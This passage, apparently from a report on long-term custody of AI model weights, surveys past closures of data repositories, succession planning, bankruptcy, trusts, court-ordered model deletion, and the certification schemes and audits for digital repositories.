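Gibson and Thaney (2026) counted nearly 200 repository closures in 25 years, more than half of them since 2018. Macgregor and Davidson (2026), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, found a much higher rate of disappearance in Europe, where 824 of 3,751 repositories (22%) no longer responded at their registered address. Their definition is broader because it includes repositories that moved without redirecting visitors, so some of that content may be safe elsewhere. Still, about 12,000 scholarly works refer to addresses that no longer work. Custodians of a model should each keep a list of who holds the other copies, so that those copies can be found if an address stops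 working.

### Two closures before 2020

The Arts and Humanities Data Service was a British national archive for digital research, with two public funders. One of them, the Arts and Humanities Research Council, announced on 14 May 2007 that it would stop funding the service in March 2008. The service had been running for 11 years and was given less than 11 months to prepare. In *Arts and Humanities Data Service decision*, Rusbridge (2007) called the decision strange and criticised how the council had announced it. The other funder soon withdrew as well.

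Times Higher Education reported that more than 800 people signed a petition and that opponents feared a decade of data would be lost. The council did not change its mind. Bellamy (2007) reported in *Arts and Humanities Research Council and the AHDS part ways* that the council kept a service for archaeology and told other grant holders to keep their material accessible for at least three years. Bellamy ridiculed the idea that universities knew enough about long-term storage to take over. According to King's Digital Lab's *Arts and Humanities Data Service*, the project's website was decommissioned in September 2017, so some of the service's work stayed online for nine years after its funding ended.

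The Digital Preservation Network was an American membership organization that copied universities' data to several existing archives. *The Digital Preservation Network (DPN) at the DLF Forum* (Weinraub, 2015) described its guarantee that members could recover their deposits for at least 20 years. The network planned to start accepting data in January 2016, and it announced its closure in December 2018.

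Schonfeld examined the reasons in The Scholarly Kitchen (2018). The network had 62 members at its peak, each paying $20,000 a year, but only 27 ever deposited anything. Many universities already used commercial cloud storage and could not see what they were getting for the extra money. Membership fell to 31, which would have cut annual fee income from about $1.2 million to $620,000.

The pricing made things worse. The network counted on selling extra space, but each member could deposit five terabytes a year at no extra charge, and only two of 60 members went over that limit, Rosenthal notes in *Digital Preservation Network Is No More* (2019). He also blames a conflict of interest. The founding libraries had archives with spare capacity and wanted other libraries to help pay for them, which was not necessarily what those libraries needed. More generally, he argues that cheap, poor preservation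 tends to drive out good preservation, because customers see the price immediately but don't see the difference in quality until decades later.

The closure probably lost no data, since the network was a broker and the underlying archives kept operating, but it still caused a lot of work. *Early Exit Strategies in Digital Preservation* (Adair, Esteva and Chang, 2019) describes two collections that the University of Texas had deposited. Staff had packaged the files carefully but had no plan for leaving the network. For one collection, the network's copies were better organised than the library's, so staff had to fetch and verify all of them. For the other, they had to confirm that every project existed elsewhere before letting the network delete its copies. Meanwhile, the university had changed its supplier of permanent identifiers, and the new one did not support the kind staff had used.

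### American repositories since 2025

In the United States, researchers had long treated federal agencies as the safest place for data, but that assumption failed in 2025. De Sherbinin (2026), who managed NASA's Socioeconomic Data and Applications Center (SEDAC), describes its end in *Things Fall Apart*. Columbia University had run SEDAC since 1998, and the center's 300 datasets included a widely used map of the world's population.

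NASA ordered the centre to stop work on 7 March 2025 and ended its contract on 30 April. By early April the data had disappeared from NASA's catalogue, although the centre's own servers were still running. NASA staff had been told not to communicate with the centre, so nobody at Columbia knew what the agency intended.

The centre had a succession plan, a 2022 agreement under which Columbia's libraries would host the data if the contract ended. But the libraries' system limited file sizes, so the collection would have had to be split. Other candidates required a programmer the centre did not have, or annual fees it could not count on paying. De Sherbinin finally wrote to the online help desk of Harvard Dataverse, a general research archive, and got a reply within hours. A team there had its own funding and staff to load the data. The collection reopened on 18 September, with some of the largest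 and oldest datasets still to be added.

The collection was about six terabytes, the size of four copies of Kimi K3, so storage space was not a problem. The rescue depended on Columbia having kept the copyright, on staff who kept working while losing their jobs, and on luck. NASA had also copied the data before the servers closed and later put it back online. However, the centre lost access to many internal files when it stopped paying for software licences and shut down equipment that other systems relied on.

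Other American data disappeared for a time. AidData reports that a famine warning system used by governments and aid agencies was offline for five months in early 2025, after the US Agency for International Development closed. The agency's archive of project records, which went back to 1975, also went offline.

Several groups are trying to make repositories more resilient. In January 2025 Joseph Gum, a data specialist, wondered why repositories had nothing like the stress tests that regulators apply to banks, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Help Us Better Understand Repository Resilience*. He helped develop scorecards to test them. ESIP, a network of earth science data specialists, used the scorecards in *Repository Resilience in Practice* (2026), along with surveys and focus groups covering more than 14 countries. It found repositories well prepared for routine work but much less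 prepared for sudden shocks. The most effective measures reduced dependence on any single funder, person, institution or system. The Center for Open Science (2026) has published a draft plan for a coalition to protect federally funded research data.

### Writing a succession plan

Certification schemes require repositories to plan for their own closure but offer little detailed advice on how to do it. *Hope for the Best, Plan for the Worst* (Recker, Pegelow and colleagues, 2026) explains a planning template that three German research institutes spent two and a half years developing. One part is for the repository that may close and the other is for a possible successor. If both fill in their parts, they can quickly see whether they are compatible. The board of CoreTrustSeal (2026), which certifies data repositories, endorsed the work in June 2026 and acknowledged that continuity can be among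 its hardest requirements to meet.

The template covers the collection and its services, the legal position, and the technical systems. It is meant as a first step and has little on warning signs or rehearsal, so the later steps in this plan draw more on the closures described above.

1. Make an inventory. Record what the repository holds, how large it is, what condition it is in and what it has promised to do with it. Decide which parts a successor must take if it cannot take everything. For model weights, the list should include software images, reference outputs, encryption keys and the location of every other copy.
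2. Check the right to transfer. Recker and colleagues advise putting a clause in each deposit contract that lets the repository pass the material to a comparable organisation if it dissolves. Secret weights may also be subject to export controls, which could rule out a foreign successor.
3. Get a named successor to sign. ISO 16363, the auditing standard, gives explicit agreements with successors as an example of good evidence. The successor should have a different main funder and should confirm that it can take the whole collection. A second choice is worth having, because the first may be in trouble at the same time.
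4. Set money aside. SEDAC needed more than five months to reopen its collection elsewhere, even with outside help. A year's costs is a sensible minimum reserve, in an account that the parent institution cannot spend on anything else.
5. Agree on a handover format. The successor should be able to use the packages without the old repository's catalogue or software. Adair and colleagues recommend storing descriptions with the files, and keeping a local record of what went where and when.
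6. Choose warning signs that start the plan automatically. These might be reserves below a year's costs, the loss of a funder that supplies a third of the income, or the departure of the only engineer who understands the system. Managers who have no fixed threshold will be tempted to wait for better news.
7. Decide who must tell whom, and how soon. The Digital Preservation Network stopped taking deposits months before it announced its closure, because lawyers had advised it not to explain. A contract can require early notice to depositors and to the successor, in confidence if necessary.
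8. Rehearse the handover. Once a year, the successor's staff should receive a large package, check its hashes and open it without help. For a model, they should also run the reference prompts. A trial with SEDAC's biggest files would have revealed the libraries' size limit years earlier.

The best time to arrange the contracts is when a repository opens, because renegotiating with hundreds of depositors later is much harder. Recker and colleagues suggest updating the rest every three years, when CoreTrustSeal certificates come up for renewal.

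A weak plan can look reassuring. It often contains a sincere promise but no name, sum of money or date. The promises in the next table all sounded adequate at the time.

| Promise | Weakness | What would have been stronger |
|---|---|---|
| BIIACS, a data repository, declared a "commitment to maintain the perpetuity of the data" | It closed in 2018, and Strecker and colleagues found neither the data nor a successor | A signed agreement with a named archive |
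| The Digital Preservation Network guaranteed recovery for at least 20 years | It relied on yearly fees and closed within three years of opening for deposits | Money for 20 years, held separately |
| Columbia's libraries would host SEDAC's data | Their system could not take the collection whole | A trial transfer |
| British grant holders would keep their data accessible for at least three years | Nobody had to keep it after that | A named archive for the years that follow |

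A plan that names a sister department as the successor deserves particular suspicion, because the custodian and its successor may depend on the same university or government, and one decision could close both.

### When the company fails or changes hands

An AI company that keeps its own weights is both depositor and custodian, so its failure would remove both at once. In a US bankruptcy, the company's property goes into an estate managed mainly for the benefit of its creditors. The estate's managers can sell the weights with the court's approval. Lenders who accepted the weights as collateral have first claim on the proceeds.

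Older models are in more danger than the newest one, which would probably survive because somebody would want to buy it. The estate can abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, and a cloud provider may delete files when the bills go unpaid. A retired model with no customers could be lost this way even if nobody decided to destroy it.

A public promise to preserve models may not be legally enforceable. Even if the promise is in a contract, a bankrupt company's estate can often reject the contract. The other party can then claim money but usually cannot force the company to keep storing the files. It may also have to share the available money with many other creditors.

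A contract that hands over the weights only when the company goes bankrupt is also risky, because US law often refuses to enforce terms that take property from a company because it is bankrupt. The custodian should instead receive its own copy, and a licence to keep it, early, while the company is healthy, since a court can reverse gifts that an insolvent company made in the years before it failed. Bankruptcy could then change what the custodian may do with its copy. US law also gives some protection to licensees of trade secrets and other intellectual property, so a licence to store and run the model is safer than the company's promise to do so.

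Bankruptcy can put sensitive material up for sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among its most valuable assets. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million and promised to follow the existing privacy policies. The customers did not choose the buyer, and they might have found another bidder less acceptable.

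A takeover raises similar problems. Someone who buys all of a company's shares takes on its contracts but can change its internal policies. A buyer of the weights alone usually takes on only the duties written into the sale contract, so Anthropic's promise to keep its models for the lifetime of the company would do little to bind that buyer unless the contract repeated it.

### Escrow, trusts and foundations

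Software companies already use escrow to reassure customers who depend on their products. The developer deposits its source code with an independent agent, which releases it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Some agents also test whether the deposit is complete enough to build a working program. An escrow agent could likewise hold a model's package and confirm that it runs.

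Escrow is less suitable as the only arrangement for a retired model. An agreement normally ends when the customer stops paying, and few customers will pay for decades to protect a model they no longer use. Escrow also requires someone entitled to receive the released material, and the escrow agent may do nothing while the parties dispute whether the release conditions have been met. An agent would be more useful as the holder of one piece of an encryption key.

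In a trust, a trustee legally owns the property but must use it for the people or purpose named by whoever set up the trust. The trustee's own creditors generally cannot take the property. Most private trusts need a beneficiary who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves, and a model cannot do that because it is not a legal person. A charitable trust can avoid this problem because a public official can enforce it. Preserving models for research and education would probably count as charitable, but preserving them for their own sake might not.

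Pet trusts are a partial precedent for a trust that benefits a model. Many US states allow them, with a person appointed to enforce the trust, and some places allow trusts for other purposes. A trust for a model could be set up the same way, but it would be legally new, and some trusts of this kind may last only a limited number of years.

A foundation, such as Internet Archive Switzerland, is a legal entity that can own copies, hire staff, sign contracts and manage an endowment. It has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it to get its holdings. In Switzerland, a public authority also checks that it follows its stated purpose. But its board can still become too close to the companies that fund it, so the founding documents should specify who appoints board members and how others can remove them.

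A foundation or charitable trust seems the best owner for the outside copies of secret weights. The company should pay the endowment when it deposits the weights, because annual payments would stop if the company failed. The founding documents should allow the weights to pass only to another body with the same duties. Otherwise, a foundation in financial trouble could sell them to pay its debts.

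### Orders to delete a model

The law can also require a custodian to destroy a model's files. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models developed with its users' photographs. The next year the commission required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to delete models built with data it had improperly collected from children. Europe's board of national data protection authorities said in December 2024 that those authorities could in some cases order the deletion of a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data.

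Copyright law might lead to similar orders. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles. In November 2025 an English court held that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures used in training. The same month, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first rulings, open to appeal. A settlement can also leave a model intact. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion required it to destroy pirated book files but not its weights.

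Deletion orders conflict with the rule that a company cannot withdraw its deposits. The rule should have an exception for binding legal orders, but not for a request from the company or a threat to sue. An order against the company may not directly bind an independent foundation in another country, but setting up the foundation to escape such orders would be a mistake. Some orders will protect people whose private records a model can reproduce, and companies and governments would have good reason to distrust an archive that ignored those orders.

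The contract should set out how the custodian will respond to a court order to delete the model. The custodian could immediately stop all use of the model, warn the other holders and ask to be heard before any deletion. It might propose sealed storage, so that nobody could run the model without the court's permission. If the order stands, every holder has to destroy its copy, including offline tapes and old backups. With a three-of-five key split, destroying three pieces makes the encrypted copies unreadable, provided nobody has kept a spare key. The custodian should ask to keep the model's hashes, test results and description, which would seldom contain the material that led to the order.

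Sealed storage would matter most if the model might have interests of its own. Courts have procedures for weighing privacy and copyright but none for considering what a model may be owed, and deletion would be irreversible if later evidence showed that the model did have interests. But a sealed copy can leak, so a court would have good reason to insist on deletion if the weights could reveal children's photographs or medical records. It would have much less reason if a company had only failed to pay for some of its training data.

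## Getting a repository audited

A company that deposits its models with a foundation can read the foundation's founding documents and accounts, but its staff will rarely see anyone check the hashes or replace a disk. Under a certification scheme, outside reviewers examine this kind of work on behalf of depositors, users and funders. The lightest scheme usually takes a few weeks of paperwork, while a full audit can take more than two years of senior staff time.

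### How the schemes developed

In 1996 an American task force on digital archiving argued that archives could not simply declare themselves trustworthy and that the field needed a certification process. After the OAIS model appeared, many institutions still declared themselves "OAIS-compliant". According to ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2025), the current text of ISO 16363, nobody had agreed on what the term meant beyond describing an archive in OAIS terms.

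The Research Libraries Group (a library consortium) and the US National Archives therefore set up a task force to write criteria that an auditor could check. Its checklist of 84 criteria came out in 2007 as Trustworthy Repositories Audit and Certification, or TRAC. The space data committee behind OAIS developed TRAC into ISO 16363, which ISO published in 2012 and revised in March 2025.

Research data archives developed a lighter approach. DANS, the Dutch national centre for research data, created the Data Seal of Approval, under which a repository assessed itself against 16 guidelines and a peer checked its answers. The World Data System, an international network of scientific data centres, certified its own members. The two schemes merged in 2017 to form CoreTrustSeal. Germany's nestor seal, which uses the national standard DIN 31644, falls between CoreTrustSeal and ISO 16363 in difficulty.

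### What an ISO 16363 auditor looks for

The LOCKSS team counted 101 requirements, or metrics, in the 2012 edition of ISO 16363 when it prepared CLOCKSS for its audit. They fall into three groups. The first covers the organisation, including its governance, staff, policies, finances and contracts. The second covers the handling of digital objects, from arrival through packaging and storage to delivery to users. The third covers risks to the technical infrastructure and to security.

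The next table gives one example from each group. The first and third use TRAC's wording, which ISO 16363 largely keeps.

| Group | Metric | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | An "appropriate, formal succession plan", contingency plans or escrow arrangements | A signed agreement with a named successor |
| Digital objects | "The repository shall document the final disposition of all SIPs" | Logs and disposal records for every deposit |
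| Infrastructure and security risk | "a process to react to the availability of new software security updates" | A register of available updates, with a risk assessment and a plan for each |

If a company delivered a submission package (SIP) of 64 weight files and the archive stored only 63, the archive's records should explain what happened to the missing file. Without such records, a deposit could be forgotten in an intake folder while both sides believed it was safe.

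Each metric comes with examples of suitable evidence, but a repository may offer other evidence. Spoken assurances are not enough. Under the standard, a repository's documents should also be consistent with one another, from its mission statement down to its daily procedures. For a collection of AI models, the policy might be to keep the original weights unaltered. An implementation plan would provide for monthly hash checks, and a procedure would set out the steps. The auditor would check the logs to see whether staff had followed the procedure.

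A repository has to satisfy the auditor on every metric. ISO acknowledges that this leaves room for judgement, because no standard can specify every detail. ISO intends audits to identify areas for improvement as well as decide whether a repository passes.

The 2025 edition made only modest changes, according to the list ISO published with it. Several metrics now refer to the "preservation objectives" introduced in the new edition of OAIS. The section on preservation planning has a new metric, and so does the section on policies, also for consistency with OAIS. ISO clarified how repositories should manage technical risks, and in many places replaced "written" with "documented" and "metadata" with "information". A repository that prepared for the 2012 edition could probably reuse most of its work.

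### Who can issue an ISO certificate

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone against them. A certifier needs approval from a national accreditation body before it can audit a repository for an accredited certificate. A companion standard, ISO 16919, sets rules for certifiers on impartiality, auditor competence, the use of outside experts and confidentiality. Most of these rules build on ISO 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, but an annex to ISO 16919 lists the special skills needed to audit a digital repository.

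ISO revised this standard in March 2025 too. The new edition clarifies when auditors may work remotely and drops the separate section on a directory of certified clients. Another annex covers audits by bodies that do not conform to the standard. Such an audit may be thorough, but it does not lead to an accredited certificate.

Very few repositories have gone through the accredited route. The best-known certifier is the Primary Trustworthy Digital Repository Authorisation Body (PTAB), set up by people who had written ISO 16363. It certified India's National Cultural Audiovisual Archives in 2017 and govinfo, the US Government Publishing Office's collection of federal documents, in 2018. In a workshop for applicants, Maja Dolinar of Slovenia's social science data archive counted two holders of an ISO 16363 certificate, probably these two, and five holders of the nestor seal (Dolinar (2025)).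 ISO certificates normally last three years, so a depositor should ask for the current certificate and check who accredited the certifier.

### CoreTrustSeal's entry test

CoreTrustSeal is much more common. By November 2025 it had certified 263 repositories, and 133 of them had a valid certificate, according to Dolinar. But it accepts applications only from repositories that meet three conditions:

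- The repository actively preserves its material for the long term.
- It takes responsibility for that preservation itself.
- It can clearly describe its designated community.

Active preservation, or level A, is the highest of CoreTrustSeal's four levels of care. Suppose a scientist deposits a spreadsheet of river heights without giving the units. At level Z, the repository stores the file and distributes it as it came. At level D, for deposit compliance, staff check the file against the repository's rules and may send it back. At level C, for initial curation, they improve the file themselves, perhaps by adding the units. At level A, they also commit to keeping the file understandable, for instance by converting it when its format goes out of use.

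Only level A qualifies. A company that stored its old models for fifty years and checked every hash would not qualify if it had no plan for keeping them usable. A repository may promise to preserve an item for a set minimum period rather than forever, and this still counts as long-term.

A repository can use another organisation's buildings, computers or staff, as long as it remains responsible for planning the preservation and making sure it happens. It must explain what each supplier does and what agreement it has with that supplier.

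The description of the designated community should cover who the users are, what methods and software they know, and how they typically use the data. In one of Dolinar's examples, a repository names immunologists as its community, although its data also interest other medical researchers.

Reviewers can apply this test before reading the whole application. CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers* (2026) tells them to look at the description of the community and at the answers on deposits, preservation planning and reuse. If these leave doubt, the board returns the application by e-mail for revision. An applicant gets up to five attempts, and the board makes the final decision on whether a repository is out of scope.

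### The sixteen requirements

An application begins with background information, numbered R0, such as what the repository holds, which level of care it provides and which suppliers it uses. The applicant must also classify the repository as "generalist" or "specialist". A repository of climate data is a specialist, but one that holds mostly social science data and also accepts other subjects is a generalist.

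Sixteen requirements follow. CoreTrustSeal treats all of them as mandatory and gives them equal weight.

| Requirement | What the repository has to show |
|---|---|
| R01 Mission and scope | An explicit, approved mission to preserve material actively and provide access |
| R02 Rights management | The rights it needs to copy, convert and share material, and a way of dealing with users who break the terms |
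| R03 Continuity of service | Plans for disasters, sudden changes and its own closure |
| R04 Legal and ethical | Compliance with the law and research ethics, with extra safeguards for data that could identify people |
| R05 Governance and resources | Clear decision-making, adequate funding and enough staff |
| R06 Expertise and guidance | Access to the right experts, and training for staff |
| R07 Provenance and authenticity | Records of who changed what, and why |
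| R08 Deposit and appraisal | Criteria for what it accepts, and a procedure for deposits that fall short |
| R09 Preservation plan | A documented approach to obsolete formats, removals and other long-term problems |
| R10 Quality assurance | Technical checks, and enough information for users to judge the data |
| R11 Workflows | Documented steps from deposit to access, including exceptions |
| R12 Discovery and identification | A searchable catalogue and identifiers that keep working |
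| R13 Reuse | Formats and documentation that suit its community as its needs change |
| R14 Storage and integrity | Fixity checks, controlled deletion and monitoring of the media at every storage site |
| R15 Technical infrastructure | Well-supported hardware and software, with a record of changes |
| R16 Security | An analysis of the risks, and protection for its buildings, systems, data and users |

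For each requirement, the applicant writes a statement, links to evidence and chooses a compliance level, either "in progress" or "implemented". Reviewers can lower the level but must give a reason.

Dolinar's sample answers show how evidence strengthens an answer. One repository writes that its closure is unlikely and offers no plan, while another links to a written agreement with the national repository that would take over. One applicant states only that it uses checksums for all data, while another explains that staff create an MD5 checksum for every file as it moves from intake to archival storage. Even the fuller answer would need more detail, because R14 requires the repository to explain how it checks each storage location.

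Some gaps automatically limit an applicant to "in progress", including a mission that does not mention preservation and the lack of a formal, written agreement with a successor. A repository can still get the seal with an "in progress" rating, although reviewers may ask for a timetable for fixing the problem before renewal. A certified repository may therefore have no successor under contract, so a depositor who cares about succession should read its answer to R03. The rules are stricter for data that could identify people, for which planned safeguards are not enough.

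### What changed for 2026–2028

CoreTrustSeal revises its requirements every three years. The 2026–2028 version, which CoreTrustSeal (2025) published on 20 November 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. The board had consulted repositories and reviewers through a public survey. In DANS's *CoreTrustSeal requirements updated following community feedback* (2025), board member Maaike Verburg calls the changes minor compared with those in the previous revision. Much of the work went into clarifying the wording, reducing overlap between requirements, and making the guidance suit an international audience.

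Verburg considered the new levels of curation and preservation the biggest change. R01 now requires a mission to "actively preserve" digital objects, where the previous version had only "preserve", which makes it consistent with the entry test. The guidance for R05 now includes a request for descriptions and diagrams of the bodies that govern the repository, and the guidance for R03 and R09 has some further explanation.

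A change to R08 may matter more than it appears to. The old version required criteria for accepting deposits that ensured "relevance and understandability" for users, but the version Dolinar presented six days before publication replaced "understandability" with "accessibility". Users may be able to obtain a file and still not understand it, so applicants should check the final text before they rewrite their deposit criteria. R13 covers understanding whichever word R08 uses.

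### From application to renewal

An application goes through these steps:

1. The repository fills in the self-assessment online. In most cases this takes a team a few weeks. The World Data System's *Best Practices & Certification Resource Hub* offers free policy templates and examples of real applications.
2. It pays an administrative fee before it receives any feedback. DANS's *Signpost Certification* therefore advises repositories to make sure they meet the requirements before they apply.
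3. A reviewer may apply the entry test.
4. Two reviewers, who work at other repositories, each read the application and its evidence. They have a month, and may discuss it but must reach their own conclusions. For each requirement they choose "accepted" or "revision". Even a broken link calls for a revision.
5. The repository answers their comments and resubmits. After five unsuccessful submissions, it would normally receive a rejection.
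6. The board approves the successful application, and CoreTrustSeal puts it online for anyone to read.

The procedure does not include a site visit, so a reviewer might notice that a policy contradicts itself but would have to trust the repository's account of what its staff do. Publishing the repository's claims adds some protection, because depositors and former employees can read them and object.

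The CoreTrustSeal lasts three years. To renew it, a repository applies again and summarises what has changed. CoreTrustSeal asks its reviewers to look up earlier comments that the repository promised to address. If a requirement is still "in progress", the repository should explain why.

About 50 repositories a year gain or renew a CoreTrustSeal certificate, or about 150 over three years, which is close to the 133 certificates that were valid in November 2025. Nearly half of all the repositories CoreTrustSeal had ever certified did not have a current certificate at that time, though some may have been renewing late. Depositors should check the expiry date, because a seal on a repository's website may have expired.

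Renewal can still take a lot of work. Rosenthal reported in 2014 that DANS estimated it had spent 250 hours of staff time renewing its Data Seal of Approval, the predecessor of CoreTrustSeal.

### The Portico audit of 2009–2010

The Center for Research Libraries (CRL) audits archives on behalf of its member libraries, which want to rely on electronic journals without risking their loss. Portico was the first preservation service it certified. Two staff members and a technical consultant carried out the audit, and a panel of librarians and other specialists advised them. *Becoming a Certified Trustworthy Digital Repository*, by Kirchhoff, Fenton and colleagues, describes the process from Portico's side.

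Preparations began in the autumn of 2008. In April 2009 Portico sent CRL its own assessment against the 84 TRAC criteria, and in August it supplied 1,225 pages of documents in five portfolios. These included financial statements, minutes, receipts for cloud storage and records of how staff had handled damaged files. Much of the material already existed, but many policies had never been set out in their own documents. Staff knew them from training classes and operating procedures and had to write them down.

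The auditors spent 19 August at Portico's office in Princeton, New Jersey, and followed content from one team to the next. They sat in on a daily meeting, then talked to the person who starts work on each new publisher and to the programmers who convert publishers' files. They also watched staff add articles to the archive and fix problems.

After the visit, CRL asked for 200 sample articles with everything in their archival packages. Portico's interface for librarians could not show all of this, so staff wrote software to export it. The auditors also wanted to know whether content came out of the archive intact, so they held a conference call with the Library of Congress, which regularly received exported copies from Portico.

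CRL certified Portico in January 2010 after a ten-month audit. Portico had been involved for about sixteen months. One manager spent roughly four months on the audit, and other staff spent another four months between them.

The Center for Research Libraries (CRL) rates a repository from 1 to 5 in each of three areas, where 1 is the lowest score that still earns a certificate. Portico got 3 for its organisation, 4 for its handling of digital objects and 4 for technology and security. CRL had concerns about 12 of the 84 criteria, of which five were organisational, three were about digital objects and four were technical.

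The most serious problem was probably that no other organisation had agreed to take over if Portico closed. CRL also thought the service's finances were not yet secure, and it could not assess the business planning because Portico had not provided the documents. Almost all of Portico's procedures ended once an article had entered the archive, and CRL wanted staff to have clear duties for testing the stored content and dealing with any problems.

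CRL asked Portico for a register of security updates and an independent security audit. It also questioned how quickly Portico could serve readers if a large publisher failed and all of its journals had to come from the archive at once.

Some concerns went beyond the TRAC criteria. Publishers had promised Portico 10,461 journals, about half of those registered with Crossref, but only 7,682 were in the archive. Portico's agreements also allowed up to 60 days between a trigger event and access, and CRL thought doctors might not be able to wait that long for a medical journal.

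CRL certified Portico on condition that it reported on its progress every two years and let CRL inspect samples of the archive. CRL had found confusing a tool that compared Portico's holdings with a library's, and Portico had rewritten it by the time Kirchhoff and her co-authors wrote their account.

### The CLOCKSS audit of 2013–2014

The LOCKSS team at Stanford, which ran the CLOCKSS archive under contract, began preparing for its audit in early 2013 and signed a contract with CRL that July. Rosenthal worked on the submission full time from June to September (Rosenthal 2014, *TRAC Audit*). The team started from the published documents of Scholars Portal, a Canadian archive that had already been through a TRAC audit.

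Scholars Portal had arranged its documents by audit criterion, which suited auditors but confused everyone else. The LOCKSS team began with a very short page for each of the 101 ISO metrics, noting what the auditors would need to see. It then wrote ordinary documents about how CLOCKSS works and linked the short pages to the relevant passages. While writing everything down, the team found that some members disagreed about how a process worked, or were following a different process from the documented one. The new documents assigned each duty to a role rather than a named person, so they would still be correct after someone left.

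CRL received the documents at the end of September and replied about six weeks later, asking for statistics, sample reports and 15 kinds of confidential administrative document. Early in 2014 it sent another 36 questions and a plan for a two-day visit. The LOCKSS team spent the two days before the visit rehearsing. They found that nobody had prepared an introduction to the system, so they wrote one overnight.

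The auditors looked hard for inconsistencies. Two of their questions came from a 14-year-old paper on the LOCKSS prototype. Two others concerned content that seemed incomplete. One was a misunderstanding, but the other exposed a real mistake in a recently released journal. CLOCKSS normally collected this publisher's articles from the web, but the publisher had sent these files directly for immediate release. The exception confused the staff, who did not follow the release procedure. They then corrected the error.

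The auditors could not inspect a sample of ordinary journals because CLOCKSS is a dark archive. Instead, they saw lists of files, released journals and the polling demonstration with made-up files. The Center for Research Libraries later reported that it could not independently verify the whole archive in any meaningful detail.

CRL announced the certification of CLOCKSS in July 2014. CLOCKSS received the first perfect score for technology and security, and Rosenthal reported that its total score matched the previous best. CRL reviewed the archive again in 2018 and raised its score for organisation from 4 to 5, according to Knowledgespeak's *CLOCKSS announces its TRAC re-certification*.

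| Area | Portico, 2010 | CLOCKSS, 2014 | CLOCKSS, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital objects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Technology and security | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total out of 15 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In 2014 CRL told CLOCKSS to fix only one TRAC problem, the lack of a formal succession plan, which had also been one of Portico's problems. CLOCKSS settled it in October 2018, when Stanford agreed to take temporary ownership of the archive if CLOCKSS failed. Stanford and three other universities, in Alberta, Edinburgh and Berlin, also agreed to host the content and open it to everyone.

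The Center for Research Libraries (CRL) also examined CLOCKSS's plan to keep articles readable without converting them in advance. CLOCKSS assumes that articles work in a web browser when they arrive, because readers would otherwise complain, and that future browsers or emulators will still open them. CRL pointed out that the first assumption does not hold for files that publishers send directly, since no reader has seen those exact files. It still considered the approach reasonable, because most of the archive may never need to be opened and repeatedly converting it would be expensive.

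### Why these were not ISO certificates

Both archives hold TRAC certificates, not accredited ISO 16363 certificates. ISO 16363 did not exist when CRL audited Portico. CRL used it alongside TRAC in the CLOCKSS audit, but could certify CLOCKSS only against TRAC because no ISO-approved system for accrediting certifiers was in place in 2014, as CRL explained in a passage that Rosenthal quotes. CLOCKSS's 2018 certificate also used the TRAC criteria. A custodian should not describe a TRAC certificate as ISO certification, though the distinction has little bearing on how carefully CRL worked.

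Rosenthal estimated that the CLOCKSS audit took between two and three person-years of senior staff time. That is 3 to 4.5 times Portico's estimate, perhaps because the LOCKSS team wrote most of its documents from scratch. He valued the results but thought it debatable whether they justified the time, which the same staff could have spent preserving more journals.

Some of the effort went into describing CLOCKSS in OAIS terms that did not fit. OAIS assumes that a depositor hands over a finished package, but journals publish articles continuously and CLOCKSS mostly collects them itself. OAIS is also little help to an archive that keeps its copies in twelve places and contracts out its operations. A dark archive can't easily define its designated community either, because nobody knows who will read a journal after its release. Rosenthal called for a revision of ISO 16363 that depended less on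 OAIS. The 2025 edition instead brought the two standards closer together.

He also proposed that repositories publish their audit documents by default, as CLOCKSS did, so that later applicants can copy what works. Confidential material can stay private. During the audit, the LOCKSS team put confidential documents on a separate, password-protected site for CRL and planned to take the site down afterwards. A custodian of secret weights could do the same with its security plans.

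### Choosing between the schemes

At $75 an hour and 150 hours a month, staff time would have cost about $19,000 for the DANS renewal, $90,000 for the Portico audit and between $270,000 and $405,000 for the CLOCKSS audit. The CLOCKSS audit would thus have cost about as much as the $306,000 endowment that would pay for all the staff work on one model at five institutions. A full audit therefore makes little sense for a custodian with a single open-weight model, but could be worthwhile for a custodian that holds many companies' secret models.

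Kirchhoff and colleagues think the decision should depend on what a repository has promised, how important its content is to its users, and whether anyone else has it. They recommend a self-assessment for repositories of every size. The Cline Library at Northern Arizona University, for example, audited itself using ISO 16363. A repository can then move up gradually, as DANS did when it prepared for the nestor seal after renewing its Data Seal of Approval. This is less disruptive than starting with a full audit, and most of the documents can be reused at the next level.

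| Option | Cost | Depth | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Staff time only | Up to the repository; it can use any of the standards | None |
| CoreTrustSeal | A fee and usually a few weeks of teamwork | 16 requirements | Two peers review the documents, without a site visit |
| nestor seal | Probably more staff time than CoreTrustSeal | 34 requirements | Reviewers check a detailed self-assessment |
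| Accredited ISO 16363 certificate | The auditors' fees and, judging by the two TRAC audits, eight months to three years of staff time | About 100 metrics | Professional auditors question staff and examine records and systems |

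## What a certificate does and does not show

A company might pay for an audit hoping that it will improve the custodian's work, reassure outsiders or make the files less likely to be lost. There is reasonable evidence that preparing for certification improves a repository's documents and procedures, and weaker evidence that a certificate raises trust. Nobody has yet shown that certified repositories lose less data than uncertified ones.

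### What repositories learn by preparing

*Repository Staff Perspectives on the Benefits of Trustworthy Digital Repository Certification* (Frank, 2023) reports interviews with 21 staff at the six repositories that held TRAC certificates in 2016. Twelve described benefits inside their organisation. One had assumed that certain policies existed, and found while preparing for the auditors that many did not. Another found that daily work often differed from what was supposed to happen. Outside auditors helped because, as one interviewee put it, staff who assess themselves can "cheat a lot, inadvertently". All 21 called certification very expensive, and six argued against its value for their repository.

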